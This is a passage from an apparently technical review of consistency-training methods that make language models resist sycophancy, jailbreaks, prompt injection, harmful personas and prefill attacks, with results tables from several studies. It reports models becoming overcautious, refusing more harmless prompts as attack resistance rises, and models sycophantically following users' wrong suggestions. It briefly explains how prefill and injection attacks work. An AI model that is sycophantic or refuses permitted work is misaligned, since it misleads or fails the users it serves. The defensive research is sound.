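| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 97.1 | 69.9 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 98.1 | 87.5 | 73.1 |

In every model, the targets that stopped more attacks also made the model refuse more harmless prompts. Two further benchmarks, one of attacks and one of harmless prompts, showed the same pattern. The choice of targets seems to have changed how readily the models refused, not how well they told harmful requests from harmless ones. MMLU accuracy was 0.5 to 1.6 points lower with the outdated targets.

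Fresh targets are the better default, especially when the alternative is answers from a much weaker model. Answers from the previous model generation may be nearly as good.

Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash as an experiment. They consider BCT "likely easier to implement in production settings" than training on hidden states, but don't report that Google uses it to train its released models. In a post about the paper, Irpan, Turner and colleagues write that they normally fix such problems by fine-tuning on static datasets.

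### Learning from answers to the wrapped prompt

BCT trains a model only on good answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) also uses bad ones. DPO trains a model to make a preferred answer more probable relative to a rejected one. Irpan and colleagues used the answer to the reference prompt as the preferred one and the answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one. This raised Gemma 2 2B's resistance to sycophancy to 72.0%, compared with 61.7% for BCT, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 86.0% to 73.0%.

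On-policy consistency training (OPCT), the method of Han and colleagues, gives feedback on each token instead of a whole answer. At every training step, the current model writes an answer to the wrapped prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then reads the reference prompt followed by that same answer, and calculates how probable each token would have been. The penalty for token $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x', y_{<t}) - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$$

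In the train example, where the current model gives "75" a probability of 0.2 and "80" a probability of 0.7, suppose the frozen copy gives them 0.95 and 0.01. If the current model writes "80", the penalty is ln(0.7/0.01), or 4.25, and training makes "80" less likely. If it writes "75", the penalty is ln(0.2/0.95), or −1.56, and training makes "75" more likely. The average penalty over the model's own samples is the KL divergence from the reference distribution, with the two distributions in the opposite order from BCT. OPCT therefore penalises the model for writing something the reference model would rarely write, whereas BCT penalises it for giving a low probability to something the reference model would write.

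OPCT trains the model on the mistakes it actually makes. In BCT, every answer begins as the reference answer did, so the model never practises recovering from a bad start. In one example from Han and colleagues, the model begins by noting that the user is confident about option D and probably wants that answer. OPCT can penalise this sentence directly. Feedback on later tokens is less reliable, because by then the frozen copy has read the user's opinion in the answer itself. The penalty also discourages the model from mentioning a cue that still influences it. Rate matching tries to avoid this problem by comparing only how often the model gives the cued answer.

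Han and colleagues trained three models to resist wrong suggestions from users. On average, the models chose the suggested option 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. Both methods also stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacker against each defended model, and OPCT still stopped about 99% of the attacks. BCT did worse, but it is unclear by how much because the paper gives conflicting figures. BCT stopped an average of 87% of attacks according to the abstract, but the attacker succeeded in 87% of cases according to the introduction and in an average of 5% according to the results section.

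OPCT also preserved other abilities better. After BCT on jailbreaks, gpt-oss-20b scored below 10% on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and instruction following, while after OPCT it kept much of its ability. But this BCT run made nine passes through a dataset built from only 100 harmful requests, at ten times OPCT's learning rate, so gentler training might have done far less damage. In the sycophancy experiment, OPCT used four new attempts at each prompt, while BCT used one saved answer per question for all its wrapped versions. Some of OPCT's advantage may therefore come from more varied training text. OPCT also costs more, at about $17 per sycophancy run compared with $1.50 for BCT.

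The reference prompt can also be the longer of the two. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave the frozen copy a relevant safety fact, such as that small children can choke on whole cherry tomatoes, and trained the model to answer as if it had seen the fact too. On questions from new subject areas, OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning of the model on the frozen copy's answers for two of three models and matched it for the third.

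Neither BCT nor OPCT requires the two prompts to share any words, so both could in principle train a model on ordinary paraphrases. The developer would still have to choose which paraphrase to use as the reference prompt.

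## Training variants to agree with one another

A model may answer "Canberra" to one wording of a question and "Sydney" to another. A developer with no answer key and no reason to prefer either wording has to build the training target from the model's own answers to all the wordings.

### Pulling variants toward their average

A symmetric loss treats all $K$ variants alike. The output distribution for each variant serves as a target for every other variant:

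$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sym}} = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \text{KL}\big(\tilde p_i \,\|\, p_j\big)$$

The tilde again marks the side that a stop-gradient holds fixed. Zhou and colleagues (2022) introduced this kind of training for language models as swarm distillation, which draws two prompt formats at a time and lets each teach the other. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, prove where it leads. For any one variant $j$,

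$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \text{KL}\big(\tilde p_i \,\|\, p_j\big) = \text{KL}\big(\bar p \,\|\, p_j\big) + \text{constant}$$

where $\bar p$ is the plain average of all the distributions. Every variant therefore moves toward the average. If one wording gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, both move toward 0.6, and the second wording changes its answer. Had the probabilities been 0.6 and 0.1, both would have moved toward 0.35, and the first wording would have lost the right answer.

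The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a common alternative:

$$\text{JSD}(p_1,\dots,p_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \text{KL}\big(p_i \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) across $K$ variants is never larger than $\ln K$, whereas KL divergence is infinite if the model gives an answer zero probability under one variant but not under another. A model can minimize either loss by giving the same answer to every question, which is the collapse problem again. Prompt perturbation consistency learning (Qiang et al., 2024) therefore adds the JSD to ordinary training on correct answers.

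The evidence for the symmetric loss on its own is poor. Zhou and colleagues reported that it raised Fleiss' kappa by a relative 14.6%. But Hejabi and colleagues found that it didn't improve agreement in their own experiments, and they cite a later test by Cao and colleagues (2024) in which it made a model more consistent but less accurate.

### Flip-Flop Consistency, step by step

Hejabi and colleagues replace the average with a majority vote. Their method applies to classification tasks, where each question has a fixed list of possible labels and $V$ prompt formats:

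1. For each format, calculate the average log probability per token of every label, and record the label with the highest value.
2. If more than half of the formats pick the same label, use it as the target. Otherwise skip the question.
3. Train every format to give the majority label, with the usual cross-entropy loss.
4. Among the formats that voted with the majority, find the $k$ most confident ones, as measured by the gap between the majority label and its closest rival. Call this group $T$ and all the remaining formats $S$.
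5. Pull the output distributions in $S$ toward the average of those in $T$, and those in $T$ toward one another.

The loss for step 5, which is the second component of the method, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\text{KL}\big(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T\big) + \beta\,\text{JSD}\big(\{q_t\}_{t\in T}\big)$$

with the weight

$$w = f_{\min} + (f_{\max}-f_{\min})\,\sigma(\Delta/\tau)$$

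Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how gradually it rises. $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups in the average log probability of the majority label. If all the formats agree and most are confident, $S$ is empty and only the JSD remains. With $k = 3$ and ten formats, seven of which predict the majority label, $S$ contains the three formats that predict a different label and four that predict the majority label less confidently.

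This loss compares the model's outputs, not its hidden states, although the paper calls it a representation alignment loss. Each $q$ is the model's probability distribution over its whole vocabulary at the positions of the majority answer's tokens.

### What the vote and the alignment loss achieve

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on 11 datasets, with 4 to 15 formats each. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, completing stories, resolving pronouns, and deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Instead of accuracy, Hejabi and colleagues report F1, a score that combines how many of a model's uses of a label are right with how many examples of that label it finds. These are averages over the 11 datasets:

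| Training | Pairwise agreement | F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| Swarm distillation | 66.5 | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Majority vote only | 78.5 | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Majority vote and alignment loss | 78.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |

The full method raised agreement by 11.6 points and F1 by 8.9, and cut the spread across formats by 3.3. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

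Nearly all of this comes from the vote. The alignment loss left average agreement unchanged and added 0.6 points of F1, which could easily be noise, since the paper reports a single result for each dataset and method. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, agreement was 77.0 with the loss and 72.4 without it, but on two other datasets agreement was about 3 points lower with the loss. The loss also adds six settings, which the researchers adjusted by hand for each dataset. A developer could reasonably start with steps 1 to 3 alone.

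The method also relies on labelled data, although its description suggests that it is unsupervised. The loss uses no correct answers, but the researchers kept the version of each model with the highest F1 on a validation set, and calculating F1 requires correct answers. For StoryCloze, a set of short stories with two possible endings, they trained on 871 examples and used 1,000 labelled ones to choose which version to keep.

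### Supervised training on several wordings

If correct answers are available, a developer can train the model directly to give them for every wording of a prompt. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, did this in two stages with models that are now obsolete. They first paraphrased the instructions for 700 tasks, paired each paraphrase with the original response, and fine-tuned on the result. The fine-tuned model then answered the paraphrased instructions and graded its own answers. The paper calls these grades "self-rewards", although the grading prompt included the correct answer. Finally, they used a ranking loss to make good answers more probable than bad ones.

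GPT-4 judged how often two responses to the same task agreed:

| Training | Vicuna-7B | Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 57.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.9% | 77.0% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrased instructions | 77.5% | 79.2% |
| The same, then ranking | 83.0% | 81.1% |

Paraphrasing and ranking account for two thirds of the gain for Vicuna, while ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of it for Llama. Whether accuracy fell is unknown because Zhao and colleagues instead report overlap with a reference text. That overlap rose along with consistency, but when the original Vicuna-13B did the grading in place of the fine-tuned version, the overlap score fell below its level before the ranking stage.

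With the RoParQ dataset, Choi fine-tuned a model to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option is correct under both wordings before answering. The loss does not compare two outputs. The model learns a routine that should make its answer depend less on the wording, but it has to write the extra text every time.

Choi measures consistency by taking the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings of each question, averaging over questions, and converting the result to a logarithmic scale. The table converts the scores back to percentage points, so lower is more consistent:

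| Model and subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
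| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Llama improved the most and was the only model to lose accuracy, dropping 5.3 points in mathematics. Its improvement is probably overstated, because Choi had kept only questions on which Llama was inconsistent, and almost any change to the model would make it look more consistent on them. Mistral and Qwen, which were not used to select the questions, changed much less.

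A second problem affects all three models. The fine-tuned versions received a prompt that asked for the paraphrase and the check, while the original versions received a plain prompt. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, and running the original models with the longer prompt would show how much.

### Multiplying probabilities across languages

In cross-language training, the variants of a question are its translations. The English and Swahili experiment described earlier used direct consistency optimisation (DCO), for which Liu and colleagues calculate a target in advance from a frozen copy of the model, $\rho$. For a question $x_1$ with translation $x_2$, and an answer $y_1$ with translation $y_2$, the target is

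$$\pi^*(y_1 \mid x_1) \propto \rho(y_1 \mid x_1)\;\rho(y_2 \mid x_2)^{\beta_1}$$

and a matching formula gives the target for $x_2$. Training then minimises the absolute difference between the model's score for each candidate answer and the logarithm of the target before rescaling. With $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 1$, neither language is privileged and both have the same target. The target also stays fixed throughout training, unlike in swarm distillation. The method needs translations and a list of candidate answers, but nobody has to mark which candidate is correct.

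Multiplying probabilities gives confident variants more influence than averaging or voting does. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.2 in each of two other languages, with the remainder in each language going to "Sydney". "Sydney" wins a vote by two to one and also has the higher average probability, 0.54. The products are 0.0392 for "Canberra" and 0.0128 for "Sydney", so "Canberra" has 0.75 after they are rescaled to sum to 1.

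Liu and colleagues compared DCO with CALM, an earlier method by Wang and colleagues (2025) that takes a majority vote across languages and then trains with DPO. They trained each model on 12 languages at once, using general-knowledge questions. The table gives changes in points:

| Model | Consistency, CALM | English accuracy, CALM | Other languages, CALM | Consistency, DCO | English accuracy, DCO | Other languages, DCO |
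|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 | +10.6 | +4.0 | +9.6 |
| Gemma3-12B | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +6.5 | +0.9 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 | +5.3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 | +9.4 | +7.5 | +7.6 |

The vote made every model more consistent but three of them clearly less accurate. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to languages in which the models guess almost at random. That can only be part of the explanation, because they left Swahili and Yoruba, the two weakest languages, out of this experiment. CALM and DCO also differ in both loss and target, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of voting.

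When Liu and colleagues used DCO to train Qwen2.5-14B on English paired with one other language at a time, its English accuracy on common-sense questions fell by an average of 2.5 points. English accuracy also fell in the Swahili experiment when both languages had equal weight. They suggest using DCO on paraphrases, where a model's confidence probably varies less than it does between languages, but they haven't tested this.

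### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a developer asks for the capital of Australia in ten wordings, and the model answers "Sydney" to six of them and "Canberra" to four. The six wrong answers form 15 agreeing pairs and the four right ones form 6, so 21 of the 45 pairs agree. If training the model to give its majority answer succeeds completely, all 45 pairs agree. PromptSensiScore then improves from 0.53 to a perfect 0, while accuracy on this question falls from 40% to 0%.

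The damage may not show up in average accuracy. If the model answers a second question correctly in six wordings and gives the same wrong answer in the other four, training raises its accuracy on that question from 60% to 100%. This offsets the fall from 40% to 0% on the first question, so average accuracy stays at 50% while agreement becomes perfect. In general, training the model to give its majority answer to every wording raises accuracy only if the majority answer is right more often than answers to individual wordings are on average.

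Hejabi and colleagues expect this condition to hold because wrong answers tend to be scattered, while right answers coincide. If the six wrong answers had been split between "Sydney" and "Melbourne", neither would have had a majority. But six of their 11 datasets have only two labels, so all wrong answers to a question are the same.

Word-sense judgment, one of those six, shows the failure on real data. Training raised Llama's agreement from 59.5 to 65.1 and lowered its F1 from 35.4 to 29.8. For Qwen, 99.6% of the validation questions had a majority label, but the F1 of those labels was 1.2. This probably means that the majority almost never gave a correct "yes". It doesn't mean that 99% of the labels were wrong. Training lowered Qwen's own F1 only from 11.5 to 10.0, perhaps because the researchers used correct answers to choose which version of the model to keep. A developer without correct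 answers might have trained for longer and lowered the F1 further.

Training on inaccurate majority labels can still improve a model. On HellaSwag, the majority labels had an F1 of only 37.8, yet training on them raised Qwen's F1 from 35.4 to 70.3, possibly because the wrong labels followed no pattern the model could learn. Wrong answers that share a cause would be more harmful, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital because it is more famous than Canberra.

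### Guarding against a wrong majority

Confidence weighting lets a confident minority outweigh an unsure majority. If the six "Sydney" wordings give "Sydney" only 0.55 and "Canberra" 0.45, while the other four give "Canberra" 0.95, the average probability of "Canberra" is 0.65, so the method picks the right answer. If the six are 90% sure of "Sydney", the average falls to 0.44 and the method picks the wrong one. Multiplying the probabilities instead of averaging them gives the same answer in both cases. Confidence weighting therefore requires access to the model's probabilities and a model that is less sure when it is wrong. A developer can test the second requirement on labelled questions, and should use ones on which the wordings disagree, because the weighting only matters for those.

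Flip-Flop Consistency's use of confidence offers no such protection. It ranks only the formats that voted with the majority, so a confident minority can't overturn the vote. Its weight $w$ also grows as the minority formats give the majority label less probability. The loss therefore pulls the four wordings harder toward "Sydney" when they consider it less likely. With the settings for one of the language-inference datasets, $w$ is 0.21 when the majority and minority formats differ by 0.2 in the log probability of the majority label, and 0.31 when they differ by 4.

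Verified labels remove the problem. If the developer knows that the answer is "Canberra", the model can be trained to give it for all ten wordings, which raises both accuracy and agreement to 100%. However, every training question then needs a reliable check, such as a person or a calculator. In the experiment on 12 languages, DPO with correct answers raised Qwen2.5-14B's English accuracy by 7.8 points, compared with 4.0 for DCO, but the two methods were nearly tied on Llama3.1-8B, at 8.0 and 7.5. It takes less work to label a random sample and compare the accuracy of the majority answer with that of a single wording. About 400 questions are enough to estimate the majority's accuracy to within 5 points. In Hejabi and colleagues' experiments, such a check would have ruled out the word-sense dataset before any training.

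Abstention can mean leaving doubtful questions out of training. Flip-Flop Consistency skips a question when no label has more than half the votes, which was the case for only 6% of the validation questions. The rule can never apply to a question with two labels and an odd number of formats, as in StoryCloze. It also would not have excluded the question about the capital of Australia. A threshold of eight votes in ten would have excluded it, but like a confidence threshold, it discards many prompt-sensitive questions, and it does not remove errors that all ten wordings share.

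A developer could also train the model to say that it is unsure whenever its answers to different wordings conflict. All ten wordings would then get the same response, which would be neither right nor wrong. Abstaining must score higher than an error but lower than a correct answer, or the model could do well by abstaining on everything. Hejabi and colleagues did not evaluate abstention. Without any training, a program can ask the model each question in several wordings and decline to answer when the model's answers conflict, but using ten wordings takes about ten times as much compute per question.

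## Training hidden states to match across prompts

Training on answers does not constrain how the model arrives at them. A developer who can read the hidden states can instead train the model so that its hidden states on a wrapped prompt match those on the reference prompt. Irpan and colleagues introduced this method as activation consistency training (ACT). The idea came from activation patching, which replaced the hidden states on a wrapped prompt with those from the reference prompt. Patching made a model follow cues less often, so they trained models to produce the reference states without it.

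### The ACT procedure

1. Run the original model on the reference prompt $x$. At every layer, save the residual stream for the tokens that both prompts end with.
2. Run the model in training on the wrapped prompt $x'$ and read the residual stream at the same tokens.
3. Average the squared distances between the two sets of states over all layers and all shared final tokens.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce this average, with the saved states as fixed targets.

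The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACT}} = \frac{1}{L\,|S|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{t\in S}\big\lVert h_{\ell,t}(x';\theta) - h_{\ell,t}(x;\theta_0)\big\rVert^2$$

where $S$ is the set of shared final tokens, $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\theta$ the current ones. The index $t$ counts from the end of each prompt, because the wrapped prompt is longer.

ACT uses only prompts, so it doesn't require generating or storing answers. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) computed the targets once before training, since the targets never change. Each training step then needed a pass over only the wrapped prompt.

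If the user writes "I think it's 80" before the earlier question about the train, $S$ includes the whole question. If the opinion comes after the question, $S$ includes only the few tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply.

Irpan and colleagues first tried to match all token positions, which led to what they call "divergent behavior". They don't explain why, but the likely cause is that a wrapped prompt has tokens with no counterpart in the reference prompt. Matching every position would pair "80" with padding or an unrelated word and train the model to represent "80" as something else. The same weights process "80" in every other prompt, so its representation would be distorted there too. Matching the tokens before the cue would be harmless but would teach the model nothing about the cue, because the original model already gives those tokens the same states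 on both prompts.

ACT uses only the final tokens, which limits its effect on a cue near the end of the prompt. When Gupta and colleagues trained models with the cue before the question and tested them with the cue at the end of the prompt, ACT reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth.

Implementations of ACT also differ in how they compute the reference states and the loss. Africa and Mani recompute the reference states at every step, apparently using the model being trained, so the target can drift between steps. This weakens the protection against collapse that a frozen model provides. They also average the squared differences over the entries of each vector, whereas Irpan and colleagues sum them. Both multiply the result by 0.0001, but with 3,000 entries per vector, the averaged loss is 3,000 times smaller, so a developer can't copy a loss weight from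 one implementation to the other.

### Matching feed-forward activations or attention patterns

Gautam and colleagues kept the paired prompts and the frozen reference but matched other parts of the transformer. Their first method is MLP consistency training (MLPCT), named after the multilayer perceptron, another term for the feed-forward network. In the models they used, this network first expands its input $z$ into a longer vector of activations:

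$$a = \text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,z) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,z$$

SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A further matrix then shrinks $a$ back to the width of the residual stream. MLPCT compares the activations before that last step, using cosine distance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLPCT}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell}\Big(1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\cos\big(a_{\ell,t}^{\text{ref}},\, a_{\ell,t}^{\text{var}}\big)\Big)$$

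Here $n$ is the number of shared tokens. Training updates only the attention weights, so it can lower the loss only by changing the information that attention passes to each token.

Attention consistency training (AttCT) works on the attention weights themselves. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every token a set of weights, adding up to 1, over the current and earlier positions. AttCT compares these weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

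$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AttCT}} = \frac{1}{L\,H\,n}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\text{JSD}\big(A_{\ell,h,t}^{\text{ref}},\, A_{\ell,h,t}^{\text{var}}\big)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. Suppose that on the reference prompt a head gives the question a weight of 0.6 and the options 0.4. On the wrapped prompt, it gives the cue 0.5, the question 0.3 and the options 0.2 (invented numbers). The JSD is 0.22, whereas KL divergence could be infinite because the cue has zero weight on the reference side. But if a developer drops the cue's position and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, both sides become 0.6 and 0.4, and the loss is zero even though half the attention goes to the cue.

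AttCT constrains which positions each head attends to, but the vectors at those positions can still differ. ACT is the most complete of the three constraints because it applies to the residual stream, which receives everything a layer computes.

Gautam and colleagues pair the shared tokens by character position, which can also match tokens before the cue. In a post about the paper, Gautam, Shah and colleagues instead describe matching the longest shared ending, as in ACT. The difference is probably small, because tokens before the cue have identical reference and wrapped states when training starts.

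### Choosing a distance

Suppose a reference state is (1, 2) and the wrapped state is (2, 4). The squared distance is $(2-1)^2 + (4-2)^2 = 5$. The cosine distance is 0, because both vectors point in the same direction. If the wrapped state is (2, 1) instead, the squared distance is 2 and the cosine distance is 0.2. So (2, 4) is a worse match than (2, 1) under squared distance but a better one under cosine distance.

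A vector's length matters even though each layer normalises its input, because the layer adds its output to the original, unnormalised stream. Adding (1, 0) to both (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives (2, 2) and (3, 4), which no longer point in the same direction. A similar problem affects MLPCT. If all the activations in a feed-forward network double, the loss stays at zero, but the network adds twice as much to the residual stream. Squared distance avoids these problems, though long vectors and large entries dominate it.

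Gautam and colleagues compared four distances for MLPCT on Gemma 3 4B, training on 4,000 prompts that contained a user's suggestion. The measure is again the biased reasoning rate, which was 0.532 before training.

| Distance | Biased reasoning rate after training |
|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.070 |
| Smooth L1 (like squared distance, but less affected by large differences) | 0.094 |
| Mean squared error | 0.164 |
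| Mean squared error after scaling each vector to length 1 | 0.358 |

They attribute the last result to the loss of information about magnitude. That can't be the explanation, because cosine distance ignores the length of the vectors too. For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

which is exactly twice the cosine distance. Averaging over thousands of entries then makes it thousands of times smaller. The best and the worst loss in the table therefore differ only by a constant factor, and the gap between them probably comes from using one learning rate for losses of very different sizes. The same problem could explain some of the gap between cosine distance and ordinary mean squared error, so the experiment is weak evidence for cosine distance.

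The evidence for using JSD as the loss in AttCT is also indirect. Gautam and colleagues tried seven losses and chose JSD because it stayed small and stable during training, not because it made the model more resistant to cues.

### Choosing layers

A developer can limit the layers that the loss compares or the layers whose weights training may change. Gautam and colleagues tested the first choice, again on Gemma 3 4B:

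| Method | Rate before training | Loss on all layers | Loss on last half | Loss on last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLPCT | 0.532 | 0.070 | 0.092 | 0.108 |
| AttCT | 0.517 | 0.005 | 0.010 | below 0.001 |

Comparing all layers worked best for MLPCT. The choice of layers hardly mattered for AttCT, and the slightly better result for the last quarter of layers could easily be due to chance.

Irpan and colleagues tested the second choice with ACT on Gemma 2 2B. Training all layers raised the model's resistance to wrong suggestions from 48.9% to 64.0%. Training only the second half of the layers raised it to 60.0%, which is about three quarters of that gain. They conclude that sycophancy doesn't depend on the later layers alone. Training only the second half also lowered MMLU accuracy less, from 61.0% to 60.0%, compared with 58.6% when all layers were trained. Training every layer is a reasonable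 default, but the case for it is not strong.

The choice of weights within each layer had a clearer effect on MLPCT. The biased reasoning rate after training was 0.070 with adapters on two of the four attention matrices and 0.036 with adapters on all four.

### ACT compared with BCT

In Irpan and colleagues' experiments, ACT and BCT were similarly effective against sycophancy. The table repeats the earlier BCT results for fresh targets and adds ACT:

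| Model | Resistance before | Resistance, ACT | Resistance, BCT | Change in MMLU, ACT | Change in MMLU, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | −2.5 | −1.2 |

The similarity holds for the four Gemma models. On Gemini, the strongest of the five, ACT barely changed resistance and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

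On jailbreaks, the two methods differed much more. These are the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash over two benchmarks of attacks and two of harmless prompts that look suspicious:

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped about 90% of the attacks that had worked before training, and ACT stopped about a third. BCT also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. Irpan and colleagues suggest that ACT teaches a model to detect fewer harmful requests than BCT does, but also to mistake fewer harmless requests for harmful ones. The Gemini figures don't clearly support this. For every 10-point drop in successful attacks, the share of harmless prompts answered fell by 2.8 points with ACT and 3.5 with BCT. With only 191 harmless prompts,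 that difference is well within the margin of error. The Gemma results fit the suggestion better. After ACT, the two Gemma 3 models answered every prompt on one of the harmless benchmarks (WildJailbreak), and ACT still stopped some attacks, though far fewer than BCT.

The combined run performed like BCT alone. It used the settings that had worked best for each method separately, including the tiny weight on the ACT loss, so BCT may have dominated the training. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from a better balance between the two losses. Gautam and colleagues also combined pairs of internal methods, by alternating between them or applying one after the other, and found no consistent gain. The single methods had already brought the biased reasoning rate close to zero on the main sycophancy test, which left little to improve.

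Other comparisons rank the two methods differently. Gautam and colleagues found that ACT nearly eliminated sycophancy on multiple-choice questions, while BCT had almost no effect. On Gemma 3 4B, for example, the biased reasoning rate was 0.520 before training, 0.001 after ACT and 0.524 after BCT. But Irpan and colleagues, who tuned the learning rate separately for each method, found that BCT clearly worked on the same model. Gautam and colleagues probably undertrained their version of BCT, so their results are stronger evidence that ACT works than that BCT doesn't.

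Gupta and colleagues also tuned each method's learning rate, and the ranking still depended on the model. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT and AttCT removed about half the tendency to follow the trained cue, and BCT removed more. On Llama 3.1 8B, both did better than BCT, though the gap between AttCT and BCT was within the margin of error.

Shah and colleagues found that ACT protected reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, against jailbreaks better than BCT did. They trained five models with up to 20 billion parameters. After ACT, a fixed set of attacks succeeded at most 4% of the time on four of the five. When they trained an attacker against each defended model, its success rate stayed near zero on three of the models trained with ACT, while BCT was much less reliable. They used about 100 pairs per model, far fewer than Irpan and colleagues did. BCT may need more examples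 because it has to teach the model to reproduce whole reasoning traces, while ACT acts before the reasoning begins.

The results on prompt injection, in which a document or other data contains instructions that the user didn't give, were more mixed. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, 29.6% of the attacks in one fixed benchmark succeeded after ACT, compared with 4.4% after BCT. Against a trained attacker, fewer attacks succeeded after ACT (37.0%) than after BCT (57.4%).

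Shah and colleagues also added a second term to both losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{benign}}$$

The benign term applies the same loss to ordinary prompts, with the same text on both sides of the comparison. For ACT, this penalises any change from the original model's hidden states on those prompts. This safeguard takes little compute, but MMLU accuracy after jailbreak training was still a few points lower with ACT than with BCT. MMLU also doesn't measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests.

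### Where internal targets helped and where they did harm

Gautam and colleagues trained each method on several kinds of failure and tested it on new examples of the same kind. Lower is better throughout the table:

| Failure and measure | Before | ACT | MLPCT | AttCT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy on MMLU: share of the bias remaining | 100% | 3% | 10% | 9% | 95% |
| Jailbreaks (ClearHarm): success rate | 35% | unclear | 37% | 27% | 36% |
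| Harmful personas: model adopts the identity | 93% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| Prefill attacks, Llama 3.1 8B: added compliance | 52% | 50% | not reported alone | 46% | 0% |
| Prefill attacks, Gemma 3 27B: added compliance | 36% | 80% | not reported alone | 36% | 0% |
| Distress after 20 rejections, general requests | 62% | 90% | 89% | 85% | 0% |
| Distress after 20 rejections, puzzles | 89% | 87% | 95% | 91% | 0% |

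The internal methods succeeded most clearly at reducing sycophancy on multiple-choice questions. They helped much less on another benchmark, which measures how often a model agrees with views the user expresses. The agreement rate there fell from 90% to between 80% and 84%, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

Only AttCT clearly changed the jailbreak success rate, and not always for the better. It lowered the rate from 49% to 24% on Gemma 3 27B but raised it from 6% to 27% on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything before training. This difference isn't visible in the table's average. ACT's effect is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. One table lists a 36% success rate for ACT, but according to another table's caption, the researchers did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

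The persona tests used prompts that lead a model to play a real or fictional person. MLPCT stopped the model from adopting harmful personas, but a judge model's rating of its responses to prompts about harmless ones fell from an average of 90 out of 100 to exactly 60 for each of the 20 personas. The identical scores suggest that the model had begun to give much the same response whoever the prompt described. With AttCT and ACT, ratings for the harmless personas stayed high, at 98 and 96, but both methods only partly suppressed the harmful personas.

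Prefill attacks place text at the start of the model's reply. Because the prompt comes first, its hidden states are the same with and without the attack, so an internal loss on them is zero from the start and can't change the model. The rise from 36% to 80% after ACT on Gemma must therefore have another cause, such as numerical error or an additional loss term. BCT works because it trains the predictions that follow the inserted text. The perfect score for MLPCT in Gautam and colleagues' summary table comes from a run that also used BCT.

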